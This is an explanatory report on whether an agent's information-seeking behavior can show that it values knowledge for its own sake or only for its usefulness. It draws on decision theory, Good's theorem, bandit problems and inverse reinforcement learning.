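# Why Behavior Alone Rarely Shows Whether Curiosity Is Terminal or Instrumental

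## Wanting information for its own sake and wanting it for its use

Curiosity is the desire to find things out. An agent (anything that chooses actions, whether a person, an animal or a program) can seek the same information for different reasons. Suppose an agent pays a small fee to look inside a closed box. It may simply want to know what the box holds, or it may want to make a good decision about whether to buy the box. An observer would see the same behavior in either case.

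*Terminal curiosity* means valuing information apart from any use it may have. *Instrumental curiosity* means seeking information only because one expects it to improve later choices. These terms follow an old distinction in moral philosophy. *Subconscious value influences on science* explains that a thing has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake and instrumental value if it is valuable for the sake of something else, and that philosophers have proposed knowledge as an intrinsic good since antiquity. This report is about the factual question of what a particular agent values, not the moral question of whether people ought to value knowledge for its own sake.

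The meaning of "curiosity" varies between fields. Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, use the word only for the terminal kind. They contrast it with the standard economic theory of information, in which people seek information only to the extent that it helps them make better decisions.

One agent can have both motives at once. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a common model in which an agent tries to maximize the sum of external rewards, such as food or money, and internal rewards for exploring and learning. Other motives fit neither definition. Golman and Loewenstein give the example of a professor deciding whether to look at her teaching ratings. She might look in order to teach better next term, or because not knowing bothers her. She might also look because she expects to enjoy the answer, or refuse because she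 dreads it. Some people turn down free medical tests whose results could guide their treatment, and neither kind of curiosity would lead them to do that. So someone who seeks information that has no use may be curious, or may be hoping for good news.

### What a signal is worth

Stating the difference exactly takes a few terms. A *belief state* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of the world at a given moment. For a box that holds either a red ball or a blue one, it might be "half red, half blue". A *decision problem* is a set of possible actions with a payoff for each action in each state of the world. The *value of information* is the expected payoff of choosing after seeing a signal, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the formula, which for a finite set of actions is

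$$V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Here θ is the unknown state, s the signal, a the action and u the payoff, and 𝔼 is an average weighted by probability. In the left-hand term, the agent updates its beliefs after each possible signal and takes the action that then looks best, and the formula averages the resulting payoffs over all the signals. The right-hand term is the highest expected payoff the agent can get without a signal. The difference is never negative because, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, an agent that receives free information can still act as it would have without it.

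*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives an example in which information changes an investor's choice. The investor can buy a bond, which yields 1 whatever happens, or a stock, which yields 3 in a good state and −4 in a bad one. The good state has probability 2/3. The stock's expected payoff is (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(−4) = 2/3, so without further information the investor buys the bond and gets 1. An investor who could learn the state first would buy the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an expected payoff of (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(1) = 7/3. The information is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3. All of that gain comes from the good state, where the informed investor buys the stock instead of the bond.

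A signal can also carry a lot of information and be worth nothing. Suppose the agent earns 1 for naming the color of the ball in the box and 0 for getting it wrong, with red and blue equally likely. It can pay a fee to look through a clouded window that shows the right color with probability q > 1/2. Guessing without looking earns 1/2 on average, and guessing after looking earns q, so the look is worth q − 1/2, or 1/4 when q is 3/4.

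Suppose the agent then gets a second, independent peek through the same window. If it agrees with the first, the agent keeps its guess. If it disagrees, the two peeks cancel out and the odds return to even, so the original guess is as good as the other. The agent never gains by switching, so the second peek is worth exactly zero, even though it changes the agent's beliefs every time. Liang sets this result as an exercise.

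*Entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, still shows how much the agent has learned. The unopened box has one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin. After one peek the agent's uncertainty averages about 0.81 bits, and after two about 0.67. *Information gain* is the fall in entropy when an agent learns something, here roughly 0.19 bits from the first peek and 0.14 from the second. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026), a study of what language models prefer to ask about, likewise separates the amount of information from its usefulness to a decision.

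We can use these two quantities to express both motives in a single price. Suppose an agent will pay up to V + λG for a signal, where G is the information gain and λ is the value it places on each bit for its own sake. A purely instrumental agent has λ = 0. If the first peek costs 0.20, this agent buys it because the peek is worth 0.25 in better guesses. An agent that cares nothing for the prize but values each bit at 1.2 also buys it, because the peek provides 0.19 bits, which are worth 1.2 × 0.19, or about 0.23, to that agent.

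Information gain, G, is only a proxy for what a curious agent wants. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent faces a screen of white noise. Every frame is new and unpredictable, so the screen is rich in information, but it has no pattern to learn, and a curious agent would soon find it dull. A better measure could replace G without changing the structure of the price.

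Both examples stop after one choice, but most agents make many. An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future its choices still bring it payoffs. Its *discount factor* is the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a payoff for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value; with 0.99, it counts for about 90%. A patient agent has more reason to accept a loss now to get something it may need much later.

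Even a slightly longer horizon can change a signal's value. The second peek is useless if the agent must guess right after it, because two peeks give the right color 75% of the time, the same as one. It becomes useful if the agent knows a third peek is coming, because going with the majority of three gives the right color about 84% of the time. An onlooker who does not know what the agent expects to happen next cannot work out what the second peek is worth to it.

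### What counts as behavior, and what behavior can identify

*Revealed behavior* covers what an agent chooses, what it pays and when it acts. A price is more informative than a choice alone because it measures how much the agent wants the information. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) used prices this way and found that about 17% of its subjects would pay for information that could not help them. Timing is also informative, since an agent may look at once or wait until a decision forces it to.

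Self-report falls outside the definition. People can say why they looked, and Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) observe in *To know or not to know?* that researchers do not have this source of evidence for other animals. But a student who reads only for the exam may tell the examiner how much they love the subject. The definition also excludes source code, even where a programmer could read in it what the program earns reward for, as well as internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) and recordings from an animal's neurons. Any of these may turn out to be better evidence than behavior, but they are a different kind of evidence, and leaving them out makes it possible to ask how much an observer can learn from behavior alone.

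A motive is *identifiable* from a set of observations if no rival motive would produce the same observations. An agent that wants the prize and an agent that wants the information itself would both buy the first peek for 0.20, so seeing that purchase doesn't identify the motive, however many times it is repeated. An observer needs a situation in which the two agents would act differently. The chance to pay for a last peek that cannot improve the guess seems to be one, provided the agent understands the odds and sees no later use for what it learns.

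That proviso matters because whether behavior can reveal an agent's motive depends on which explanations the observer considers. If the only candidates are an agent with correct beliefs that wants only the prize and one that values knowledge for its own sake, a few well-chosen offers will tell them apart. If the observer also considers agents that have mistaken beliefs, hope for good news, or have plans the observer has not thought of, the same offers may do little to show which kind of agent is choosing. Researchers who try to infer an agent's whole reward function from its behavior face a more general form of this problem.

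### Why a drive arose and what the agent values

Much confusion about curiosity comes from treating two questions as one: why an agent has a drive, and what the agent values. Animals that felt hunger survived because eating gave them energy, but a hungry animal wants the food and doesn't calculate its energy needs. Curiosity may work the same way. Evolution, or the training of an artificial agent, may favor a drive to know because knowledge tends to be useful, and the resulting agent may then value knowing for its own sake.

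Biologists find this pattern plausible. People read novels to learn what becomes of the characters. Such information-seeking brings no immediate benefit, but Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that it probably helps with future problems by giving people a richer picture of the world. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, examine why people and many animals give something up to predict rewards they cannot control. Their models indicate that these preferences are well suited to problems that animals face in natural environments. If so, the preference is useful on average across an animal's life, even when a particular choice brings no benefit.

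Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, build the two levels into a formal model. An outer process, standing in for evolution, favors reward functions that lead to success across many environments, while the agent inside each environment only pursues the reward function it has. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, three of the same researchers, Barto, Singh and Lewis, are more skeptical. They argue from the evolutionary perspective that no hard feature divides intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones and that rewards lie along a continuum. This is a fair point about where rewards come from, since on an evolutionary account even the pleasure of eating exists for the sake of something else. But it doesn't settle whether a given agent would still want to know something once knowing it had no further use to the agent.

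Why would selection produce a drive for information when an agent could calculate the value of information case by case? Nagel compares animals with AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose training rewarded it only for winning. AlphaZero learned a great deal about chess without any curiosity. But a chess player can see the whole board, and a game lasts about 40 moves a side. In nature, most of what matters is out of sight and rewards are rare. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a little like this. By one estimate that Nagel cites, a player pressing buttons at random would reach the first reward once in 500,000 attempts. A learner that also finds surprise rewarding has something to guide it until it reaches such a reward.

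Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that a capable mind need not be curious in the way people are. He thinks people use one word for three things: a pleasure that humans value for its own sake, a drive through which evolution produced certain behavior, and the behavior itself, which helps a mind figure out the world. A capable AI will probably need the behavior, since it will have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it has an explanation. That doesn't mean it will value finding things out for its own sake. Soares compares this to survival: an AI that wants to fetch coffee can work out that being hit by a truck would prevent this, and avoid trucks for that reason, without fearing death.

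The obvious objection is that curiosity seems to lead to discoveries that calculation would miss. Someone notices an odd patch of dirt, has no reason to think it important, digs anyway and finds treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, replies that a mind with no taste for discovery could still learn from past cases that oddities sometimes prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and odd patches of ground when digging takes little effort. This stretches the textbook formula, which sums over particular answers and their benefits, but the motive remains instrumental. The supplement concedes that language models may end up with instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. It still expects a superintelligence to settle on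 pure calculation, because a drive wastes effort on things like useless puzzle games. This efficiency argument has more force for a mind that can redesign itself than for one that is still learning.

One reader of Soares's post commented that capabilities like curiosity are learned, and that training will produce them if and only if they raise an agent's reward. On this view, curiosity appears only if the world holds enough novelty and the agent can act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of learning it. Another reader expected powerful AI systems to have real curiosity drives by default, because a system has to become capable before it can plan its way to curious behavior, and a drive gives it extra reward to learn from in the meantime.

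The claim that useful drives are simply learned doesn't settle whether an agent wants information for its own sake or for its use. Training can reward an agent for investigating, but both a taste for knowledge and a good estimate of its usefulness will make an agent investigate. The first commenter described an agent that estimates usefulness and has learned the best possible way to explore. It might seem curious to a naive observer, but it would place no intrinsic value on information and would not explore in some of the places where the observer expected it to.

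## Why later usefulness can explain almost any search for information

An observer can explain almost any search for information as purely instrumental, even when the agent gives something up to get the information, if the observer has enough freedom to choose what future the agent expects or what decision the information is supposed to serve. The reasoning starts from a theorem about information that an agent can get without giving anything up.

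### Free information and the ideal agent

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a bettor who is thinking of backing a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and a different probability given that fact and many others. If, as some philosophers held, a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence, both figures are correct, and it is hard to say why the bettor should use the one based on more evidence.

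In a three-page note in 1967, the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian agent never lowers its expected payoff by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Such an agent assigns a probability to every relevant possibility, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it learns something, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

The proof is short. Let k stand for a possible result of looking, and let f(k, a) be the probability of that result times the expected payoff of action a given the result. An agent that doesn't look has to take one action for all results. An agent that looks can take the best action for each, and

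$$\sum_k \max_a f(k,a)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_k f(k,a)$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. The two sides are equal only if the same action is best whatever the result.

Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, illustrates the theorem with a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. You can bet on the next toss, and someone offers to tell you how the previous one landed. Before you hear, the chance of heads is 3/4. Suppose the bet wins 1 on heads and loses 4 on tails. Its expected payoff is 3/4 − 1 = −1/4, so you would decline. Hearing that the last toss was heads raises the chance of heads to 5/6 and the expected payoff to 1/6, so you accept. If you hear tails, the coin must be fair, and you decline. The chance of hearing heads is 3/4, so the information is worth 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8. If the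 bet lost only 1/2 on tails, you would accept it whatever you heard, and the information would be worth nothing.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the assumptions behind Good's proof. Looking must be free, and it must not change the thing the agent looks at or the actions available afterward. Skyrms illustrates this second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it early to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then act on the result. For example, a prisoner who expects a captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees has good reason not to look.

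Whether the theorem holds also depends on which theory of rational choice the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Skyrms considers an agent that judges an action by what the action is evidence of, and that is offered a free peek into the opaque box. The agent foresees that after peeking it will take both boxes, whatever it sees. Since taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, it refuses the peek. *Can free evidence be bad?* reports another failure of the theorem, for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as the belief that the chance of rain is somewhere between 30 and 60 percent.

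When its conditions hold, though, Good's theorem implies that wanting to make good decisions is enough to make an ideal agent willing to accept any free information. Seeing the agent accept it therefore doesn't show whether the agent also values knowing for its own sake.

### A long future can justify a high price

When getting information takes money or effort, the expected gain has to outweigh what is spent, and the gain grows with the number of choices the information can improve. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who anticipated part of Good's argument in 1931, compared the total gains of two bettors who each choose a gamble on many separate occasions, one starting with more evidence than the other. The extra evidence can improve every bet the better-informed bettor makes.

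For example, an agent might live on a source of food or money that yields 1 unit a day. A nearby unexplored source yields 2 units a day with probability 0.01 and otherwise yields nothing. The agent can spend 5 units to find out immediately which kind it is. If it doesn't look, it should stay with the known source, since the unexplored one yields only 0.02 units a day on average. If it looks, it has a 99% chance of finding nothing and returning to the known source, and a 1% chance of moving and gaining an extra unit every day from then on. With T days left, staying without looking yields T units, while looking yields 1.01T − 5 on average. Looking therefore yields more on average when more than 500 days remain.

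If a hundred agents like this one looked, an observer would see about 99 of them pay 5 and find nothing. We would expect the same from creatures that just wanted to know what was there. But the failures are not evidence against an instrumental motive, because the calculation that justified looking already included the high chance of finding nothing.

In general, if looking costs c, the chance of a useful discovery is p, and the discovery would bring an extra g each day, then looking pays when

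$$T>\frac{c}{p\,g}$$

An observer can usually see c. The other three numbers are harder to determine, because p is one of the agent's beliefs, g depends on what it values, and T depends on how long it expects to benefit. If the observer can choose them freely, any finite c has an instrumental explanation. If c is 1,000, the search makes sense for an agent that sees one chance in a thousand of gaining 10 a day and expects to benefit for more than 100,000 days. With the same chance of success, it also makes sense for an agent that expects to benefit for just over 100 days, if the discovery would bring 10,000 a day.

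Impatience limits this less than one might think. With a discount factor of β per day, even an endless future is worth only as much as 1/(1 − β) undiscounted days. At β = 0.99 that is 100 days, so the look in the example is worth at most 1 and the agent never gives up 5 for it. At β = 0.999 it is 1,000 days, so the look is worth 10 and the agent gives up the 5. The two agents discount tomorrow almost equally, and an observer who saw only their everyday choices might not be able to tell them apart.

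The purchase, like the first peek through the clouded window, also fits a terminal motive. The agent is 99 percent sure that the unexplored source is worthless, so its uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, and looking removes all of it. An agent with no use for the answer would still pay 5 to look if it valued each bit at 62 or more. An agent with 300 days left that valued each bit at 25 would also pay, because looking would add 3 to its expected earnings and satisfy curiosity worth just over 2.

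The observer can't assume just any numbers. An animal that lives for two years can't have 100,000 days ahead of it. The numbers must also be consistent from one choice to the next. If the observer explains why an agent gave up 5 for a look by saying that the look was worth 6, the same agent should refuse to give up 7 for it. The value of the look should also fall by 0.01 with each day that passes. An observer who knows the agent's horizon can check for this decline, but one who doesn't can explain a late search by supposing that the agent expects to live longer or has some other use for what it learns.

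### The best way to explore

The agent in the example could buy the answer, but more often an agent can learn about an option only by using it and giving up what it could have earned elsewhere in that time. Mathematicians study this trade-off through the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machine levers that pay out at unknown rates. An agent that always pulls the lever with the best record so far may never find a better one, but it wastes pulls on bad levers if it keeps trying new ones.

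In the 1970s John Gittins found the optimal policy for a large class of these problems. It gives each lever a score, now called the *Gittins index*, and always pulls the lever with the highest score. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, states it as

$$m(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^{t}\,r(x_t)\,\big|\,x_0=x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^{t}\,\big|\,x_0=x\big]}$$

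Here x is what the agent currently knows about the lever, r is the reward from a pull, β is the discount factor, and τ is a rule for when to give up on the lever. The index is the highest average reward per pull, with later pulls discounted, that the agent can get from this lever alone if it can quit at any time. The freedom to quit makes an unfamiliar lever attractive because the agent can drop it after a few pulls if it is bad and keep pulling it if it is good. Equivalently, the index is the fixed reward per pull that the agent would find exactly as good as the lever.

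Weber's table of indices for β = 0.9 shows how much immediate reward an optimal agent will give up to learn. If an agent has never pulled a lever that pays either 1 or 0, and considers every payout rate equally likely, it expects to win half the time. But the lever's index is 0.7029, so the agent should choose it over a lever that it knows will pay 70 percent of the time. The table also applies to a doctor choosing between two drugs, one that has worked once in three trials and another that has worked five times in eleven. Their estimated success rates are 40 and 46 percent, but the first drug has the slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156. A doctor who cares only about the discounted number of cures should therefore give the first drug to the next patient, though an onlooker might well think the doctor chose it out of interest in the drug rather than concern for the patient.

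*Gittins Allocation Indices* describes the Gittins index as combining an action's expected payoff with the value of the information the action brings. Some learning programs get a separate bonus for gathering information. An agent that follows the Gittins index doesn't need one, because it explores only to raise its total reward.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, sum up the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They introduce it through a problem called Pandora's box. An agent faces several closed boxes, pays a cost c to open any one of them, and in the end keeps the prize from a single open box. The index m of a closed box with a random prize v is the solution of

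$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v-m,\,0)]=c$$

This is the guaranteed prize, m, that would make the agent indifferent about opening the box. The unexplored source is a single box that holds 2T with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so 0.01(2T − m) = 5, which gives m = 2T − 500. The agent should open the box when m exceeds the T it can already count on, which again means when T is more than 500.

With several boxes, the best choice can look like a mistake. Scully and Terenin give an example in which the agent already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. One holds 14 half the time, and the other holds 18 one time in five. Both are otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, it should choose the box that may hold 14, which improves its expected result by 1, compared with 0.6 for the other. Because it can open both, it should start with the box that may hold 18, which has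 an index of 13 against 12. That order earns 11.4 on average, and the reverse order earns 11.3. An observer who assumed that the agent was planning only one step ahead would think it had chosen the less useful box, and might wrongly conclude that it likes long shots.

Scully and Terenin also warn that the index gives a perfect solution only for a limited range of problems. In more general settings, the best policy is often too hard to compute. This is a problem for the observer as well as the agent, because the observer must know how much exploration an animal's interests require before saying that it explores more than that. Outside the simple cases, nobody may be able to work that out.

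### The same signal in different decision problems

So far the observer has changed the future while keeping the decision fixed, but can also change the decision while keeping the signal fixed.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives a medical example. A patient has hurt a hand, and the injury may be a sprain, a simple fracture, or a fracture in which the bone has moved. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any information about which it is helps the doctor choose. Suppose an insurer then also covers rehabilitation exercises, which are better than nothing for a fracture and not much worse than rest for a sprain. When the doctor is unsure, exercises are now the sensible choice, and a scan that shifts the odds only slightly is worthless because the doctor would prescribe them either way. If the insurer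 instead covers surgery, which makes sense only when the doctor is confident that the bone has moved, information keeps all its value or gains some.

Suppose two observers see the doctor pay the same price for the same weak scan. One thinks the doctor can only choose between a cast and no treatment, and will call the scan prudent. The other thinks exercises were also an option, and will wonder whether the doctor was just curious.

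Whitmeyer's general result concerns a curve that plots the agent's best attainable expected payoff against its beliefs. The curve is always convex, meaning it bends upward, because someone who is certain can pick the right action, while someone in doubt has to compromise. Information becomes more valuable, for every signal and every starting belief, exactly when the curve becomes more convex. An observer who can choose which actions and payoffs to attribute to the agent can therefore shape the curve as needed. The next question is how many tastes for information the observer can reproduce this way.

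### When a taste for information matches a decision problem

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, answer this question exactly. They begin with a single piece of news, which moves an agent from belief b to belief b′. Its value in a decision problem is

$$v(b',b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[u(a^*(b'),\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[u(a^*(b),\theta)\big]$$

where a\*(b) is the best action under belief b. In words, it is how much better the new choice is than the old one, judged by the new belief. Suppose a bet wins 0.5 if some claim is true and loses 0.5 if it is false. News that moves an agent from 49 to 90 percent confidence in the claim is worth 0.4, because the agent now takes a good bet that it would have declined. News that moves it from 51 to 90 percent is worth nothing, because it was going to bet anyway.

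Now take any rule that assigns an amount of information to each change of belief. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the rule equals the value of news in some decision problem if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The amount is never negative.
- It is zero when beliefs do not move.
- When two signals arrive one after the other, the expected total does not depend on which comes first.

These conditions are mild, and none refers to actions or payoffs. A researcher might set the same conditions for a sensible measure of how much someone has learned.

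Frankel and Kamenica show that the conditions are sufficient by constructing the decision problem. The agent announces a probability for each possible state of the world. When the true state is revealed, the agent receives a penalty equal to the amount of information, as measured by the rule, that would have moved it from its announcement to certainty about the truth. The agent does best to announce what it believes, and the value of news in this game equals the value the original rule assigns. So for every taste that meets the conditions, there is a forecasting contest that would make a purely instrumental agent value news in the same way.

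A matching result covers measures of uncertainty. Any measure qualifies if it is concave, meaning that no signal can raise it on average, and is zero when the agent is certain. Entropy and the variance of an unknown quantity both qualify. Frankel and Kamenica don't claim to have discovered this result, which restates the known fact that the curve of best attainable payoffs is convex and that every convex curve comes from some decision problem. Frank Ramsey sketched such a curve in the 1920s, in a two-page note proving a version of Good's theorem, and Skyrms reproduces the sketch.

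*The Value of a Stochastic Information Structure* (Azrieli and Lehrer, 2004) considers an observer who knows only how much an agent benefits from each possible source of signals, not what the agent does or what it believed at the start. The data fit an ideal Bayesian with some decision to make exactly when two conditions hold. First, each signal adds to the source's value its probability times a number that depends only on the belief it produces. Second, blurring several signals together, so that the agent learns only that one of them occurred, never makes the source more valuable. If the data meet these conditions with one starting belief, they meet them with any other that rules nothing out.

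An agent that values bits of information for their own sake is terminally curious, but it still passes this test of whether its appetite for information is consistent with rational decision-making. It passes because each signal contributes according to the entropy of the belief it leads to, and making signals harder to tell apart never lowers entropy on average. Azrieli and Lehrer discuss entropy and observe that only its curvature matters for ranking sources of information, so another function with the right curvature would work equally well.

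### A fair coin and two motives

A fair coin has landed out of sight, and a signal reports the correct side 90 percent of the time. One agent values each bit of information at 1 and has no use for the answer. Before the signal its uncertainty is one bit. Afterward it is 90 percent sure of one side, and its uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469$$

The signal removes 0.531 bits, so this agent will pay up to 0.531 for it.

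Another agent cares only about its score in a forecasting game. It announces a probability for each side of the coin and scores 1 + log₂ a, where a is the probability it gave to the side that came up. Without the signal, its best announcement is one half for each side, which scores 0. With the signal, it announces 0.9 for the side the signal favors, and scores about 0.848 when the signal is right and −2.322 when it is wrong. Its average score is then 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.531, so this agent will also give up as much as 0.531 for the signal.

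Under a logarithmic score, an honest forecaster's expected score falls by one unit for every unit its entropy rises, so each signal is worth the same to both agents, whatever they believe to begin with. The match therefore doesn't depend on the number 90 or on the coin being fair. More offers of this kind would never distinguish the two agents, however cleverly an experimenter chose them.

Ordinary goals can give information the same value as a logarithmic score does, though such a score may seem contrived. Frankel and Kamenica trace the idea to a 1956 paper by John Kelly on gambling. Suppose a gambler can bet on the coin at even odds and wants a fortune to grow as fast as possible over many rounds. With a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, the gambler should stake 80 percent of the fortune on the favored side each time. The fortune then multiplies by 1.8 when the signal is right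 and by 0.2 when it is wrong, an average of 0.531 doublings per bet. Someone designing a code to store messages in as few symbols as possible also values information by the bit.

Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect. Suppose an agent expects to face a yes-or-no decision about the coin, but doesn't yet know how confident it will have to be before "yes" becomes the better answer. If every threshold from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and taking the bet is worth the agent's confidence minus the threshold, Frankel and Kamenica's results imply that the 90 percent signal is worth 0.08 to it. They show that this agent values every signal in proportion to how much the signal reduces the variance of the unknown state. If very high and very low thresholds are more common than middling ones, in a particular proportion, the agent values signals by how much they reduce entropy. With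 only two possible states, every decision problem is equivalent to some bundle of these yes-or-no decisions. An agent that doesn't know which decisions lie ahead can therefore have purely practical reasons for what looks like a general appetite for knowledge.

Frankel and Kamenica note that no decision problem with finite payoffs gives entropy exactly. The bundle that imitates it needs more and more decisions as the thresholds approach 0 or 100 percent, too many for any ordinary probability distribution to describe. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since a forecaster who calls something impossible and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty. This would matter for an agent that reaches complete certainty. For one whose beliefs always stay between 1 and 99 percent, a version of the score with finite payoffs gives information exactly the same value.

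### Tastes that fit no decision problem

Some ways of valuing information fail Frankel and Kamenica's conditions, so no instrumental motive would produce the same preferences. For example, suppose an agent values news about the coin by how far it shifts the probability of heads. Telling it how the coin landed moves that probability by 0.5. Now give it the 90 percent signal first and the answer afterward. The signal moves the probability by 0.4. The answer then moves it by another 0.1 nine times in ten, and by 0.9 the one time in ten that the signal was wrong, for an average of 0.18. The total is 0.58, so this agent would prefer to get the signal before the answer. An agent that values information in bits would have no such preference, because the signal provides 0.531 bits and the answer then adds an average of 0.469, which together equal the one bit it would have gained by hearing the answer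 at once.

Other measures have the same problem. Frankel and Kamenica show that no true distance between beliefs can equal the value of news in any decision problem. They also show that if somebody paid for information by distance, a seller could split one report into two and collect more for the same content. The only payment schemes that never reward a seller for delaying are those that match the value of news in some decision problem.

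A taste for getting information in pieces may not be rare. A football fan who avoids the final score in order to watch the whole match seems to want the news gradually, even though the score would reveal the result at once. Receiving information in pieces can be useful to an instrumental agent only if it has a decision to make before the last piece arrives, and even then it would do at least as well to have the whole answer at the start.

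Information avoidance fails the conditions more directly, because it gives news a negative value, which Good's theorem rules out for an ideal agent. But here too an observer can find an instrumental explanation. A patient who turns down a free medical test may worry that an insurer will see the result, in which case the test isn't free. In a game, a player can lose by being better informed if the other players know about it and change their strategy. Someone who doubts that they will think clearly after bad news fails another of Good's conditions. A refusal is strong evidence against a purely instrumental motive only when an observer has reason to think that no such explanation applies.

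### Recovering the decision from the choices

The results so far show that an observer can usually find a decision problem that fits an agent's choices. In one respect, though, those choices reveal a great deal. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?* (2024), Whitmeyer asks what someone could learn about an agent's decision problem from the agent's rankings of signals alone.

The method is to find kinks in the curve of the agent's best attainable payoff, plotted against its beliefs. The curve is straight while the same action stays best and bends where another takes over. Information that only moves the agent's beliefs along a straight stretch is worthless to it, while information that carries them across a bend is valuable. So if the agent doesn't care whether it gets an extra detail, an observer can infer that the detail wouldn't change what it does. If it strictly prefers to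 have the detail, the curve must bend somewhere in the range of beliefs the detail could produce. Indifference to extra detail is also a natural thing to look for when testing motives.

Whitmeyer proves that a finite list of such rankings is enough to identify every action that is ever uniquely best and the beliefs at which the agent would take it. An observer can't tell from the rankings what the actions are called or whether two of them are duplicates. The observer also can't tell the scale of the payoffs, because doubling all the stakes leaves every ranking unchanged. Finding the scale takes a few comparisons of how much more the agent values one signal than another. The only part of the payoffs then still unknown is whatever the agent gets regardless of what it does. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's starting beliefs to work out what each signal is worth to it.

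This is weaker evidence that choices reveal motives than it seems, because Whitmeyer assumes from the start that the agent is a Bayesian maximizer of expected utility that values signals only for a decision it has to make. Under that assumption, the rankings show which decision the agent faces, but they can't show that it faces one at all, because the assumption rules out any other reason to prefer information.

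If an observer applied the method to the agent that values bits for their own sake, they would find a bend wherever they looked and would keep adding actions to the list, because this agent cares about any detail that might shift its beliefs. The observer need not reach a contradiction, since any finite set of signals can lead to only finitely many beliefs. For each of those beliefs, the observer can invent one action that does not really exist but would be best there and give exactly the payoff implied by the agent's taste for bits. The resulting decision problem reproduces every price the observer has recorded.

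An agent with both motives is no easier to analyze. Its choices among signals depend on a single curve, the sum of a part from its decisions and a part from its taste for knowing. Both parts are convex, so their sum is convex and could have come from decisions alone. For example, a prize for guessing the coin plus a taste for bits produces the same curve as that prize plus a logarithmic score. The agent's choices reveal the sum, but an observer can divide it only by knowing from some other source which decisions the agent expects to face.

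## The same ambiguity when reward functions are inferred from behavior

Machine learning researchers face a more general form of this problem. In *reinforcement learning*, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), hoping both to teach machines by example and to learn what natural systems are pursuing.

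Economists do much the same under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the inferred rewards improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. So the method can be very useful, even though the reward function it finds is never the only one that fits the behavior.

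### What the observer sees and assumes

In the standard setting, the observer knows the environment: its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. The observer also sees the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. To infer a reward function from the policy, the observer must also assume how the agent's choices follow from its rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioral model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

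Three such models are common. An *optimal* agent always takes an action with the highest expected total discounted reward. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward. A *maximum causal entropy* agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, and plans with that bonus in mind. Entropy here measures the randomness of the agent's actions, not its uncertainty about the world.

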